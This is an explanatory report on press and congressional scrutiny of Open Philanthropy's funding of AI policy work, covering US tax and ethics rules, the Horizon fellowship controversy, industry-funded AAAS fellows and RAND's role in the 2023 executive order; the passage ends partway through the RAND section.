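# Press and Political Scrutiny of Open Philanthropy's Influence on AI Policy

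## Open Philanthropy and the ways its money can reach AI policy

Open Philanthropy is an American philanthropic funder and adviser that took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It is the largest philanthropic funder of work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It also pays for malaria prevention, vaccine research, farm animal welfare and campaigns to build more housing. Since 2023 reporters, venture capitalists, industry groups and US officials have accused it of using its grants to steer AI legislation and public opinion. Whether an accusation holds up often depends on which legal entity paid, what the law lets that entity pay for, and what the recipient then did.

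### The money and the name

Moskovitz and Tuna give through their foundation, Good Ventures, which has no staff of its own, according to *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Stanford PACS's interview with Tuna. Instead of hiring, the couple started a joint project with GiveWell, a charity evaluator. The project became Open Philanthropy, which separated from GiveWell in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Open Philanthropy's staff find, investigate and recommend grants, and Good Ventures or one of several other legal entities awards the money. The donors also help oversee the staff who advise them. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* lists Tuna as chair and Moskovitz as a member of two boards, one over the company that employs the grantmakers and one over the nonprofit that employs the researchers.

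Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, put the organisation's giving so far at $7 billion and its likely total for 2026 at $2 billion. About half of that $2 billion is for global health charities that GiveWell recommends, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. The only figure for AI as a whole is an outside estimate. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest of funders, added up published grants and estimated that about $400 million went to AI safety in 2025, out of a total of just over $1 billion. The next largest funder, Longview Philanthropy, directed about $60 million. The same digest has Coefficient Giving spending $1 billion on AI safety in 2026. That looks high, because with another billion going to GiveWell's charities, nothing would remain for animals or pandemics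 unless the total exceeds $2 billion. Coefficient Giving's own figures cover only technical AI safety, where its grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, according to chief executive Alexander Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving because it wanted more donors. For most of its history it had worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures", as its communications director wrote in *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), and many outsiders thought the two were the same. The word "open" also no longer fit. In the early years staff published notes on nearly every conversation with an expert, but they stopped as the organisation grew. By 2025 more than $200 million a year came from donors other than Good Ventures. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported at the renaming that outside donors had mostly funded global health,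 so the money for AI grants probably still comes largely from Moskovitz and Tuna.

### From existential risk to policy

Many of the early staff were sympathetic to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to find how to do the most good. A donor who thinks this way compares causes before picking charities, asking how many individuals each problem affects and how badly, how much others already spend on it, and whether money can make a difference. Existential risk, meaning the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects, does well by these criteria even when the odds are small, because the loss would be so great. Berger described the case for AI to Smith as "a low probability, but a really big outcome". Hardly anyone else was funding AI safety when Open Philanthropy started doing so in 2015.

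Coefficient Giving's *AI Program Update* (2025) argued that markets neglect safety because its benefits go to everyone, that competition gives each developer a reason to underinvest in it, and that governments have been slow to respond. If competition discourages investment in safety, a company that slows down alone loses ground, so a rule that binds all developers becomes more attractive.

Open Philanthropy was public about its interest in AI policy. Its late 2020 post *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* divided the field into research and "practice and influence", meaning work to get governments and companies to adopt good ideas. Early recipients included Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the Center for a New American Security, the Wilson Center and the RAND Corporation, all of which advise or write for people in government.

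In 2020 the funder was much less sure which policies it wanted. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, according to the post, or might raise it by handing the lead to countries with lower standards. A footnote illustrated the problem with numbers. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing. Its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units. If it also has a 20 percent chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected value falls to 40 − 20 = 20 units, and each unit of benefit costs twice as much. For this reason the funder often passed over goals that might backfire, and it had no concrete list of policies to pursue. The post is evidence against claims that the funder had a fixed legislative programme from the start, although it is now six years old and the funder's views may well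 have firmed up.

In the interview with Smith, Berger also defended philanthropy as suited to causes that have a strong ethical argument but would not necessarily win a majority vote. Few people mind the lack of a majority when the cause is malaria nets, but many critics object to it when the aim is a law that binds everyone.

### Five routes from donor to policy

How far a donor may go in influencing policy depends mostly on what kind of organisation holds the money. Good Ventures is a private foundation, a type of charity usually funded by one family or company. Most of the think tanks and advocacy groups discussed in this report are public charities, which normally have a wider base of support. Both types fall under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code and may not take part in election campaigns (Chung 2024, *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*). Public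 charities may lobby within limits, but private foundations are in effect barred from lobbying by a tax. According to Robinson Bradshaw's *Understanding the Limits on Lobbying by Grantmakers*, a foundation that lobbies owes 20 percent of what it spent, and its managers owe a further 5 percent.

US tax law defines lobbying narrowly. According to a general guidance letter from the IRS (2004), the US tax agency, a foundation lobbies when it gives a view on specific legislation to legislators, their staff or officials who are helping to write it. It also lobbies when it gives such a view to the public along with a call to action. The definition excludes some nonpartisan analysis and technical advice to a legislature, as well as contact with executive branch officials about regulations and other policy that is not legislation. A think tank can therefore use a foundation's money to help an agency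 draft a rule on AI without lobbying under the tax code.

Research grants to think tanks are the most straightforward route. A foundation may give a public charity general support, which the charity can spend on any of its work, provided that the two have no oral or written agreement to use the money for lobbying. In an example from the IRS's *General support grants to public charities*, a foundation owes no tax even though the charity told it that it lobbies on mental health laws and later spent the grant on that lobbying. Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* reproduces the record of a general support grant made in 2025, which gave $11,510,081 over two years to a think tank that works on AI standards and the governance of computing power. Grants for a single project are more restricted and may not exceed the part of the project's budget that is not for lobbying. If a project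 costs $1 million and $200,000 of that is for lobbying, the foundation can give up to $800,000.

Foundations must list their grants in a public annual tax return and, unlike most exempt organisations, must also name their donors, according to the IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications*. A think tank, however, need not publish its donors' names. Some grants that Coefficient Giving recommends also go through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a sponsoring charity from which a donor suggests gifts. The sponsor reports the grant but not who suggested it.

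A donor can also fund fellowship programmes, which place specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies while an outside body covers their salaries. This arrangement was at the centre of the first press controversy, in 2023. Tax law treats such programmes as education, so foundations can support them, and the main limits come from government ethics rules. A criminal statute generally forbids outsiders to top up the pay of executive branch employees for their government work, but the Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets agencies borrow staff from universities and certain nonprofits, which can keep paying them. House ethics guidance allows outside bodies to pay congressional fellows if the programme mainly educates the fellow and the fellow's duties do not benefit the sponsor. The foundation's tax return shows its grant to the organisation that runs the programme, but not which offices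 took the fellows or what they worked on.

Training has a similar but slower effect. Tuna told Stanford PACS that one of the three aims of the AI safety work is a "talent pipeline" into government, civil society and academia. Berger told Smith that regulators could later hire the experts philanthropy supports now.

Advocacy groups try to change minds about policy more directly, and those that are public charities can choose to have the tax agency judge their lobbying by a spending formula. Under the formula in the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*, a group that spends $5 million a year on its charitable work may spend $400,000 on lobbying, which is $225,000 plus 5 percent of everything above $1.5 million. The allowance is capped at $1 million. Political Law Briefing (2026) confirms that no more than a quarter of the allowance may go on grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public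 to contact legislators. A group that overspends pays a 25 percent tax on the excess, and one that does so persistently can lose its tax exemption. Charities report their lobbying totals in their tax returns. Those that employ enough lobbying staff must also register with Congress and report each quarter which issues and bills they work on. They must also name any outside organisation that both helps to fund the lobbying and takes an active part in planning or controlling it.

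A donor who wants to fund unlimited lobbying needs a 501(c)(4), or social welfare organisation. Coefficient Giving has one, which has filed its tax returns as the Open Philanthropy Action Fund. A foundation cannot pay for such an organisation's lobbying, because any grant it makes to an organisation that is not a public charity must expressly ban lobbying, according to Adler & Colvin's *Lobbying Overview for Private Foundations*. The money has to come from other sources, and gifts to the Action Fund are not tax-deductible. In 2024 the fund had revenue of $83.2 million and expenses of $58.6 million across all the funder's causes, not only AI, according to ProPublica's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund*.

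A 501(c)(4) may also do electoral work, as long as campaigning and other activity outside its exempt purpose do not become its primary activity. The Congressional Research Service has observed that how to measure this is unsettled. A 501(c)(4)'s public return lists the grants it makes, but its donors can remain undisclosed. Under the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule B (Form 990)* (2024), a social welfare organisation keeps donors' names on file and has to give them to the agency only if asked.

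Finally, Moskovitz and Tuna can make political donations as private citizens, without going through a charity. Federal law caps an individual's donations to a candidate at $3,500 per election in the 2025–26 cycle, but it does not cap donations to super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. This route has the fullest disclosure, because federal committees must publish the name and employer of anyone who gives more than $200. However, if a 501(c)(4) gives to a super PAC, the public filing usually lists the organisation but not its donors.

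### Funding, direction and effect

Three claims about Open Philanthropy need different evidence: that it paid a person, that it told that person what to say, and that it got a law passed. Critics often move from the first claim to the second and then to the third.

Tax returns and grant pages can prove funding, but not that the money changed anyone's opinion, because a funder naturally picks people who already agree with it. A recipient's writing from before the grant is a better guide to whether their opinion changed. Funding can still influence a debate without changing anyone's mind, because it determines which opinions have full-time staff. That is a fair subject for criticism by itself in a field where one funder gives more than six times as much as the next.

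Direction means that the funder shaped the work. Good evidence would be a grant agreement that prescribes conclusions, emails in which a program officer edits a draft bill or picks a witness, or a grantee who lost support after taking a position the funder opposed. Grantees who publicly contradict the funder and keep their grants would be evidence against it. In his letter, Berger warned colleagues against treating grantees "almost like subcontractors", but he also praised cases where staff had recruited a founder or "effectively" incubated an organisation. The warning is evidence of the funder's intentions, not of its conduct. If the funder helped create a group and supplies most of its budget, the group may follow the funder's wishes without being told them, and no document would record this.

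Effects on law are even harder to prove. Open Philanthropy's 2020 post opens with a case in which the steps from grant to law are unusually well documented. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on nuclear proliferation, for which Ash Carter and his colleagues wrote a report on the security of Soviet weapons. Carnegie's president arranged for them to brief Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, and Nunn later said the report had an "astounding effect". Carter stayed after the meeting to draft legislation with the senators' aides, and the resulting Nunn–Lugar Act paid for the dismantling of thousands of warheads. But a footnote in the post quotes Carter's later recollection that the senators and their aides had already been working on a similar scheme, so the foundations may have hastened or improved a law that Congress would have passed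 anyway.

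## The 2023 report on AI fellows in Congress and federal agencies

The first big press controversy over Open Philanthropy's influence in Washington was about fellowships it funded. On 13 October 2023, Politico published Brendan Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. He reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a young and little-known nonprofit. Congress was preparing to regulate AI at the time, and the three senators Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer relied on for that work each had a Horizon fellow.

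### Horizon and its fellows

Horizon started as a project inside Open Philanthropy. Its co-founder and executive director, Remco Zwetsloot, had worked for a few months as a contractor at OpenAI and then helped launch Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whose main funder was Open Philanthropy. When hiring at Georgetown, Zwetsloot found it less risky to hire a policy specialist and teach them some AI than to hire an engineer with no policy experience, and few programmes could train the engineers. He explained in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that Open Philanthropy agreed to incubate a training programme because he had no experience of running a nonprofit and no charity to run it through. In 2022 the funder set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. Horizon then became a separate charity and spent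 $2.66 million in its first year on its own.

Fellows first took about ten weeks of part-time, mostly online training in policymaking. They then interviewed with possible host offices. If a fellow and an office agreed, Horizon paid the fellow to work there full time for one or two years. Most fellows earned $105,000 a year in 2023, and recent graduates earned $70,000. Zwetsloot said that Horizon did not want to pay so much that it attracted people who would later refuse a government salary.

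Bordelon asked the congressional hosts what their fellows did.

| Host | Fellow's field | The host's answer to Politico |
|---|---|---|
| Sen. Martin Heinrich (Democrat) | AI | The fellow works under senior aides, and the senator decides policy |
| Sen. Mike Rounds (Republican) | AI | No reply |
| Sen. Todd Young (Republican) | Biosecurity | The fellow has little to do with AI policy |
| Sen. Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | AI, straight from a job at OpenAI | Would not say whether the fellow was helping with the senator's AI licensing plan |
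| House Science Committee | AI | The fellow works under the committee's policy staff |
| Senate Commerce Committee | AI | The fellow worked mostly on the CHIPS and Science Act, and the committee later hired the fellow |

"More than a dozen" is therefore easy to misread, because it includes fellows at think tanks such as the RAND Corporation, and Bordelon's list of agencies (Defense, Homeland Security and State) mixes current and former fellows. Excluding the biosecurity fellow and the one the Commerce Committee had hired, there were four AI fellows in the congressional offices Bordelon named. That is still a lot, since two of them worked for senators at the centre of the legislation and a third worked for a senator with his own licensing plan.

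Open Philanthropy's 2022 funding and the fellows' placements are well documented. Photographs show two of the fellows at the Senate's AI Insight Forum in September 2023, a meeting of senators with technology executives and researchers that was closed to the press. The amount Open Philanthropy paid after 2022 was unknown. Its spokesman, Mike Levine, said the number was "in flux", and Zwetsloot did not answer when Bordelon asked what share of Horizon's budget still came from the original donor.

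The headline's claim that the network "took over Washington" is an inference, and other outlets soon made stronger ones. Four days later, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in Fortune, in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence" across the capital. "Covertly" is hard to reconcile with the fact that Horizon's website listed fellows and where they worked, and Bordelon used it as a source.

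### The rules on outside pay

Bordelon wrote that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows nonprofits to pay fellows both in agencies and on Capitol Hill, and Lazzaro repeated this. The Act covers staff whom agencies borrow from outside, but the permission for congressional offices comes from each chamber's ethics rules.

Both chambers forbid private subsidies for official work. In the House the ban extends to free labour, because an ethics committee decided in 1977 that there was no logical difference between giving a member money and giving services. It made an exception for educational fellowships that do not give special interests an undue advantage. The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) gives the example of a scientist whose employer, a drug company, keeps paying her while she spends a year with the Science Committee. The Science Committee may accept her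 help if she does not work on legislation that would directly benefit the company. But according to the manual, House rules "technically" cannot bind people who are not House employees, so the member has to enforce them.

The Senate's rule is stricter as written. The Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts* bars a fellow whose pay comes primarily from "a single company, individual, or industry" from working on issues related to that funder's interest. In the answer to a common question on the same page, the committee omits "primarily" and applies the ban to any fellowship with outside funding.

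A Horizon fellow who worked on AI in the Senate in 2023 could well have broken this rule, since nearly all the money for the first fellows came from Moskovitz and his wife. It depends on what counts as an "interest". If the word means a financial stake, what matters is how much Moskovitz stood to gain from AI legislation. If it also covers causes that a donor cares about, a fellow paid mainly by Open Philanthropy could not have worked on AI at all, and by the same logic a health foundation's fellow could not work on health policy. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, took the broad view, telling Bordelon that congressional fellows should stay away from any issue in which their funder has specific policy interests. Bordelon did not report that either chamber's ethics committee had ruled on Horizon.

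Disclosure rules also differ between the chambers. A senator who hosts a fellow paid by an outside source for more than four weeks must publicly report who pays the fellow and how much, at the start of the fellowship, every quarter and at the end. The House had no such requirement and no way to track who paid for its fellows, according to POGO's *Congress Still Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*. Even the Senate report covers only the direct funder. For a Horizon fellow, that entry would probably be Horizon, and a reader would have to look up Horizon's donors to find the connection to Open Philanthropy.

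David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who for years chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, similarly said the use of Horizon suggested an attempt to mask where the fellows came from. He compared it to a pro-Israel lobby paying for foreign policy experts through a seemingly independent foundation. The intermediary does make the donor harder to see, but it is less clear that anyone chose it for that reason. A new programme needs a legal entity to employ people, and Open Philanthropy described its support on its own website.

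### Long-term risk and present harms

The critics Bordelon quoted at most length were academics who wanted AI regulated but objected to which problems were being prioritized. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who had attended the September forum, thought a preoccupation with human extinction would draw lawmakers' attention away from harms existing systems were already causing, such as bias, misinformation and threats to copyright and privacy.

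This argument assumes that lawmakers' attention is scarce. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who co-wrote the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, defended that assumption, saying that Congress tires of technology quickly, so there is a sense that "we get one shot". A spokesman for RAND replied that analysts can discuss catastrophic risks and other effects at the same time. This is true, but it does not address how much Congress will take in.

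Levine said that many of Open Philanthropy's AI policy grantees did not particularly share its concern with catastrophe. Zwetsloot said that Horizon did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks or direct fellows to particular offices. However, Bordelon found an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 stating that the fellowship would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". Open Philanthropy also wrote in the document that it wanted "ideological diversity" and did not expect applicants to hold any particular worldview. Horizon's later page on the fellowship left out the sentence about shared interests. The document shows that Open Philanthropy told applicants what it cared about in the year it fully funded the fellowship, which probably made people with the same concerns likelier to apply, but it does not prove that there was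 an ideological test. The first cohort could have leaned toward Open Philanthropy's views even if, as Levine said, the funder had no active role in "screening, training, or placement".

The fellows' work is a better test, although the evidence is thin. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that fellows had worked on auditing AI tools for equity, on technology infrastructure in Africa and on biotechnology research in Russia, and that one had helped run a federal programme for free home COVID tests and masks. Zwetsloot chose these examples, but equity audits are very close to what Raji wanted Congress to care about.

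The mood in Congress also changed within about a year. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* described a loose lobbying campaign, led by IBM and Meta, that had already caused key lawmakers to tone down their more worried rhetoric. One was Representative Ted Lieu, who said in 2023 that he was "freaked out" by frontier AI. By the time of the article, he co-chaired the House's AI task force and was unconvinced that Congress had to crack down on advanced systems. The fellows may have had some effect in 2023, but if their network had taken over Washington, its influence should have lasted longer.

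### Raji's argument about licensing

Raji's other objection was economic. Under a licensing regime, which Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley had included in a legislative framework, a company would need the government's permission to work on advanced AI. Raji argued that only the large firms already in the lead would be able to comply, so the rule would protect them from competitors. Economists call it regulatory capture when rules end up serving the companies they were meant to restrain. The obvious beneficiaries were OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and both had ties to Moskovitz and Open Philanthropy.

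Levine replied that rules aimed at the most powerful models would impose costs on companies that already had vast resources, while start-ups and independent researchers who built less dangerous systems would not have to comply. Bordelon noted that many AI experts disputed this, and Venkatasubramanian said that limits on who may work on "risky" AI would give today's leaders an advantage.

Raji and Levine were mostly talking about different companies. A start-up that stays below the threshold gains from the exemption, as Levine said, but one that wants to build its own frontier model has to cross the threshold, and only that kind of start-up threatens the leading companies directly. Suppose a licence costs $20 million a year to obtain and keep. That is 1 percent of the budget of a developer with $2 billion, but 20 percent of the budget of a challenger with $100 million. Raji's argument therefore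 holds for competition at the frontier unless the government charges or inspects small entrants less. How much the argument matters depends on how the cost of a licence compares with the cost of computing power, which already keeps most challengers out.

All of this could have happened without anyone at Open Philanthropy wanting to protect OpenAI or Anthropic. The two companies disagreed about licensing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had urged Congress to adopt it, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had come out against it in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners", an objection similar to Raji's. According to Bordelon, Anthropic had the closer personal links to Open Philanthropy, so a scheme to enrich the funder's friends poorly explains the support for licensing.

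Licensing was also less closely linked to Horizon than to Open Philanthropy's other grantees. The licensing advocates Bordelon identified worked at think tanks, including RAND and the Center for a New American Security. The only Horizon fellow with a possible connection to licensing had come straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Blumenthal, who had a licensing plan. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether the fellow was helping with the plan, and said that the senator made his own decisions and put consumers ahead of industry.

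### Ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

Bordelon detailed Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2016 Altman led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company, and the next year Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. Asana and OpenAI shared a board member. In 2021 Moskovitz joined a $124 million investment round in Anthropic. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI governance grantmaking, sat on Anthropic's board. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive and by then its director of AI strategy, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had once lived with her brother Dario, the company's chief executive.

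Levine said that the money for OpenAI was a grant for safety work and bought no shares, and that Muehlhauser held no financial interest in Anthropic. He called the idea that the funder, its donors or its grantees acted for money "misguided". Moskovitz promised that any returns from the Anthropic investment would go back into philanthropy.

These answers address private enrichment, and the promise about returns is substantial, but they leave other conflicts of interest in place. If Anthropic does well, Moskovitz has more to give away, and so more influence over the field. A company director has duties to the company even if he owns none of it. People also tend to trust a firm run by a spouse or an old friend. A conflict of interest does not require bad faith, which is why ethics rules usually call for officials to disclose an interest or step aside whether or not it swayed them.

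Stretton made a much stronger charge, that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress". That is inaccurate for Horizon. Bordelon did not report that OpenAI or Anthropic had paid for the fellowship or chosen any fellow, and the offices picked their own fellows. The connections ran from an investor in one of the companies to his philanthropy, then to a nonprofit, a fellow and a senator. These connections are real, but a company could not have used them to instruct a fellow unless several people in between had cooperated.

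### Whether a fellow changed a bill

Bordelon wrote that the fellows placed in Congress seemed to have "direct roles in writing AI bills". His evidence was a page on Open Philanthropy's website that listed "drafting legislation" as something fellows would do, the photographs from the forum, and the offices' reluctance to describe their fellows' work. He did not identify a clause that a fellow wrote, a memo that changed a senator's mind, or a message from Open Philanthropy to a fellow.

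The fellows probably helped write bills, which is ordinary work for congressional aides, and offices took them because they lacked people who understood the technology. It is harder to tell whether the bills would have read differently if someone else had funded the fellows. Heinrich, Rounds and Young already led the Senate's work on AI, and offices choose their fellows, so a senator interested in catastrophic risk may have picked an expert who shared that interest. Distinguishing a fellow's influence from a senator's existing views would require drafts from before and after the fellow arrived, or an account from a colleague who watched the fellow argue for a change. No such evidence has come to light for any Horizon fellow in Bordelon's article.

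Defending the fellowships, Zwetsloot said that government needs its own technical experts, partly "to not be overpowered by corporate lobbying", and that he hoped programmes like his would one day be unnecessary. He and Levine both noted that other groups pay for congressional technology fellows, naming TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS).

### Fellows with industry money

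Seven weeks later, on 3 December, Politico's *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for six AI fellows whom AAAS had placed in the Senate. The fellows worked for the Banking Committee and for Senators Heinrich, Rounds, Ron Wyden, Bill Cassidy and Mark Kelly. *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (2023), a note from the Washington law firm Akin Gump, lists the same six offices. Heinrich and Rounds now each had one fellow supported by Open Philanthropy money and another paid for partly by AI companies.

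The idea came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who still advised the company's chief executive and also advised OpenAI. Over dinner in July, Mundie told the head of AAAS that its next regular class of fellows would arrive too late for the debate on AI, then wrote to friends at the companies to ask for money. AAAS moved quickly, and Wagstaff (2026), a computer scientist who became Kelly's AI adviser through the programme, recalled a panel interview on 15 August, a job offer three days later and a flight to Washington on 30 August. Two of the cohort had worked for Google, Microsoft or Meta.

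AAAS said that the companies supplied roughly 35 percent of the money and had no say in who became a fellow or where the fellows went. Horizon had defended itself in much the same way. Stretton repeated an earlier objection and compared the arrangement to large banks paying for staff on the Banking Committee. The donors' financial interest was far more direct than at Horizon, because they were the companies that Congress was considering regulating. But AAAS does better under the Senate's "primarily" test, because the AI industry, at 35 percent, was not the main funder of its fellows. A single couple's philanthropy had paid for nearly all of Horizon's first cohort.

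The two programmes were also less separate than the comparison suggests. Zwetsloot told Bordelon that Horizon had given AAAS $150,000 in "leftover general funds" to help start the AI cohort. *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, Impala's database entry on Horizon's grantmaking, also lists $240,000 for TechCongress and $544,000 for the Federation of American Scientists, which Bordelon named as a funder of technology staff in the executive branch. Horizon has therefore funded both of the programmes that it and Open Philanthropy cited as precedents.

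TechCongress is still the most useful comparison because it changed its funding to deal with this problem. Its first backer was Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, but by late 2023 it had refused corporate money for two years and relied on foundations such as Knight and Ford. It also avoided fellowships on a single technology, and its founder, Travis Moore, called it a "red flag" when an applicant wanted to work only on AI. Horizon, by contrast, recruits people for AI and biotechnology, the two fields in which Open Philanthropy sees the greatest danger. A programme that never takes a position on a bill can still reflect its donor's priorities in the experts it looks for.

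Outside funding for congressional fellows was common by 2023. AAAS alone placed more than 270 scientists and engineers in Congress and federal agencies that year, mostly without corporate funding. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a centre-right think tank, thought relying on such fellows did damage no matter who paid for them, because they tend to leave within a year or two and take their expertise. At TechCongress, two thirds of fellows wanted to stay in Congress, but under a third did. Companies also reach congressional staff in other ways. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a technology industry nonprofit flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin to meet executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia and other companies that wanted Congress to override state AI laws.

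### The Washington Examiner on export controls

In November 2025 the Washington Examiner, a conservative outlet, published Robert Schmad's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Schmad repeated the outline of the Politico investigation and some of its quotations, including Stretton's, but focused on export controls, the restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which many effective altruists support. The critics in 2023 had feared that the fellows would crowd out civil rights issues and entrench large AI developers.

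Profiles that Horizon had published of two fellows provided some evidence of their work on export controls. One had done work "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The other had researched the controls at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that administers them. Both received offers to stay on in government.

Schmad's other example was Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who hosted a Horizon fellow and in August 2025 introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying top-end chips. Senators later included the bill in their version of the annual defence authorisation act. While the fellow was there, Banks's office also wrote letters with Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren's office about Nvidia's dealings with China. Banks's office did not respond when the Washington Examiner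 asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill, so the only evidence offered for the fellow's influence is the timing.

The two profiles are stronger evidence than anything in the 2023 coverage, since they come from Horizon and describe work on a specific policy. They do not show that the fellows introduced the policy to their offices. National security hawks support export controls for reasons unrelated to effective altruism, and a committee or bureau that handles the controls will give a newcomer work on them. Horizon told the newspaper that it does not "take or advance particular policy positions" and that host organisations decide what fellows do. A source close to Horizon said some fellows were sceptical of effective altruism, and some had published essays against its apocalyptic arguments and against heavy regulation.

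Schmad also counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had taken Horizon fellows as well. These placements make a partisan motive unlikely, but they would also be consistent with a funder wanting allies in both parties.

### Horizon by 2026

The fellowship programme kept growing after the publicity. In *Senior Program Associate*, a job notice from early 2026, the Horizon Institute for Public Service reported a total of more than 80 fellows since 2022, including some placed in the White House. It said it was training and placing 35 more that year, its largest cohort yet. TechCongress's 2026 placement list, *Where They're Serving*, had 15 fellows, all in Congress. In the summer of 2026, Horizon was again recruiting fellows, to start work in 2027.

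Congress still wants AI fellows. Irwin (2026), in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign Congress is...*, found in October that no member of the House appeared to employ anyone who worked only on AI. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was about to become the first, through a fellowship he had advertised.

Horizon's protections against donor influence look much as they did in 2023. Zwetsloot said then that a written fundraising policy required Horizon to work independently of its donors and to turn down anyone who seemed to want particular policy outcomes from the fellowship. Horizon told applicants for the 2026 cohort that the host organisation "fully supervised and directed" their work. That keeps Horizon out of a fellow's daily tasks, but it does not meet Stretton's request that fellows be required to stay off issues that matter to a large donor. The Senate's guidance,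 which includes a pay threshold for 2025, still leaves the supervising senator to judge whether a fellowship is mainly educational.

The largest change is in how the money reaches Horizon. The Washington Examiner reported that Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, but Cause IQ, a directory of nonprofits, lists only $3.9 million in contributions that year. One likely explanation is that charities usually record a multi-year grant as income when the donor promises it, even if the payments come later. Horizon also earned $419,000 on its investments in 2023, which suggests it was holding enough money to cover several years of spending at its early rate.

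The 2024 tax records listed in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* start with other funders: $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust, for a purpose given only as "health", and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. Both organisations sponsor donor-advised funds, so the records do not show whose money it was. Horizon may have found new donors, as Zwetsloot had said it must. But Coefficient Giving also uses such funds, so an outsider can no longer tell from these records whether Moskovitz and Tuna still pay for most of the fellowship.

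## RAND's grants and the Biden executive order on AI

In mid-December 2023, two months after the article on Horizon, Bordelon reported in Politico that the RAND Corporation, an Open Philanthropy grantee, had played a key role in the executive order on AI that President Joe Biden signed on 30 October. This was a more specific claim about Open Philanthropy's influence than the Horizon article had made. RAND is a nonprofit research organisation that has worked on national security for the US government for 75 years. Its president and one of its senior scientists had told Congress which AI rules they wanted before Biden signed the order. Anyone can compare their testimony with the final text, whereas outsiders cannot see what a fellow argued for inside a Senate office.

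### RAND's part in the drafting

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, summarised Politico's findings in a letter to RAND's president, Jason Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He wrote that a senior information scientist at RAND, a title held by Jeff Alstott, and several colleagues had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had worked particularly on Section 4, on AI safety and security. Cruz added that Matheny had openly admitted RAND's help a few days before the order was signed.

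RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, described a smaller contribution, saying that RAND had made initial recommendations for some provisions. An AI researcher who spoke to Politico thought RAND's role was improper because it had proposed key provisions instead of helping officials write down priorities they already had. The researcher said this moved RAND from technical assistance to an "influence operation", as quoted in Liberty Nation, a conservative site. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) reported Hiday's reply that RAND exists to do research and share it with policymakers. RAND did not deny taking part, and advice on an executive order does not count as lobbying under tax law. Nobody has published the drafts, which would show how much of the wording came from RAND.

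RAND's Matheny had also held senior technology posts at the White House from March 2021 to June 2022, and his colleague Alstott had worked for the National Security Council and the White House science office. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used records released under the Freedom of Information Act to show that Matheny had brought in Benjamin Buchanan, a colleague from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, to help shape the administration's AI policy. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university each month. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had answered only to Biden and senior White House staff.

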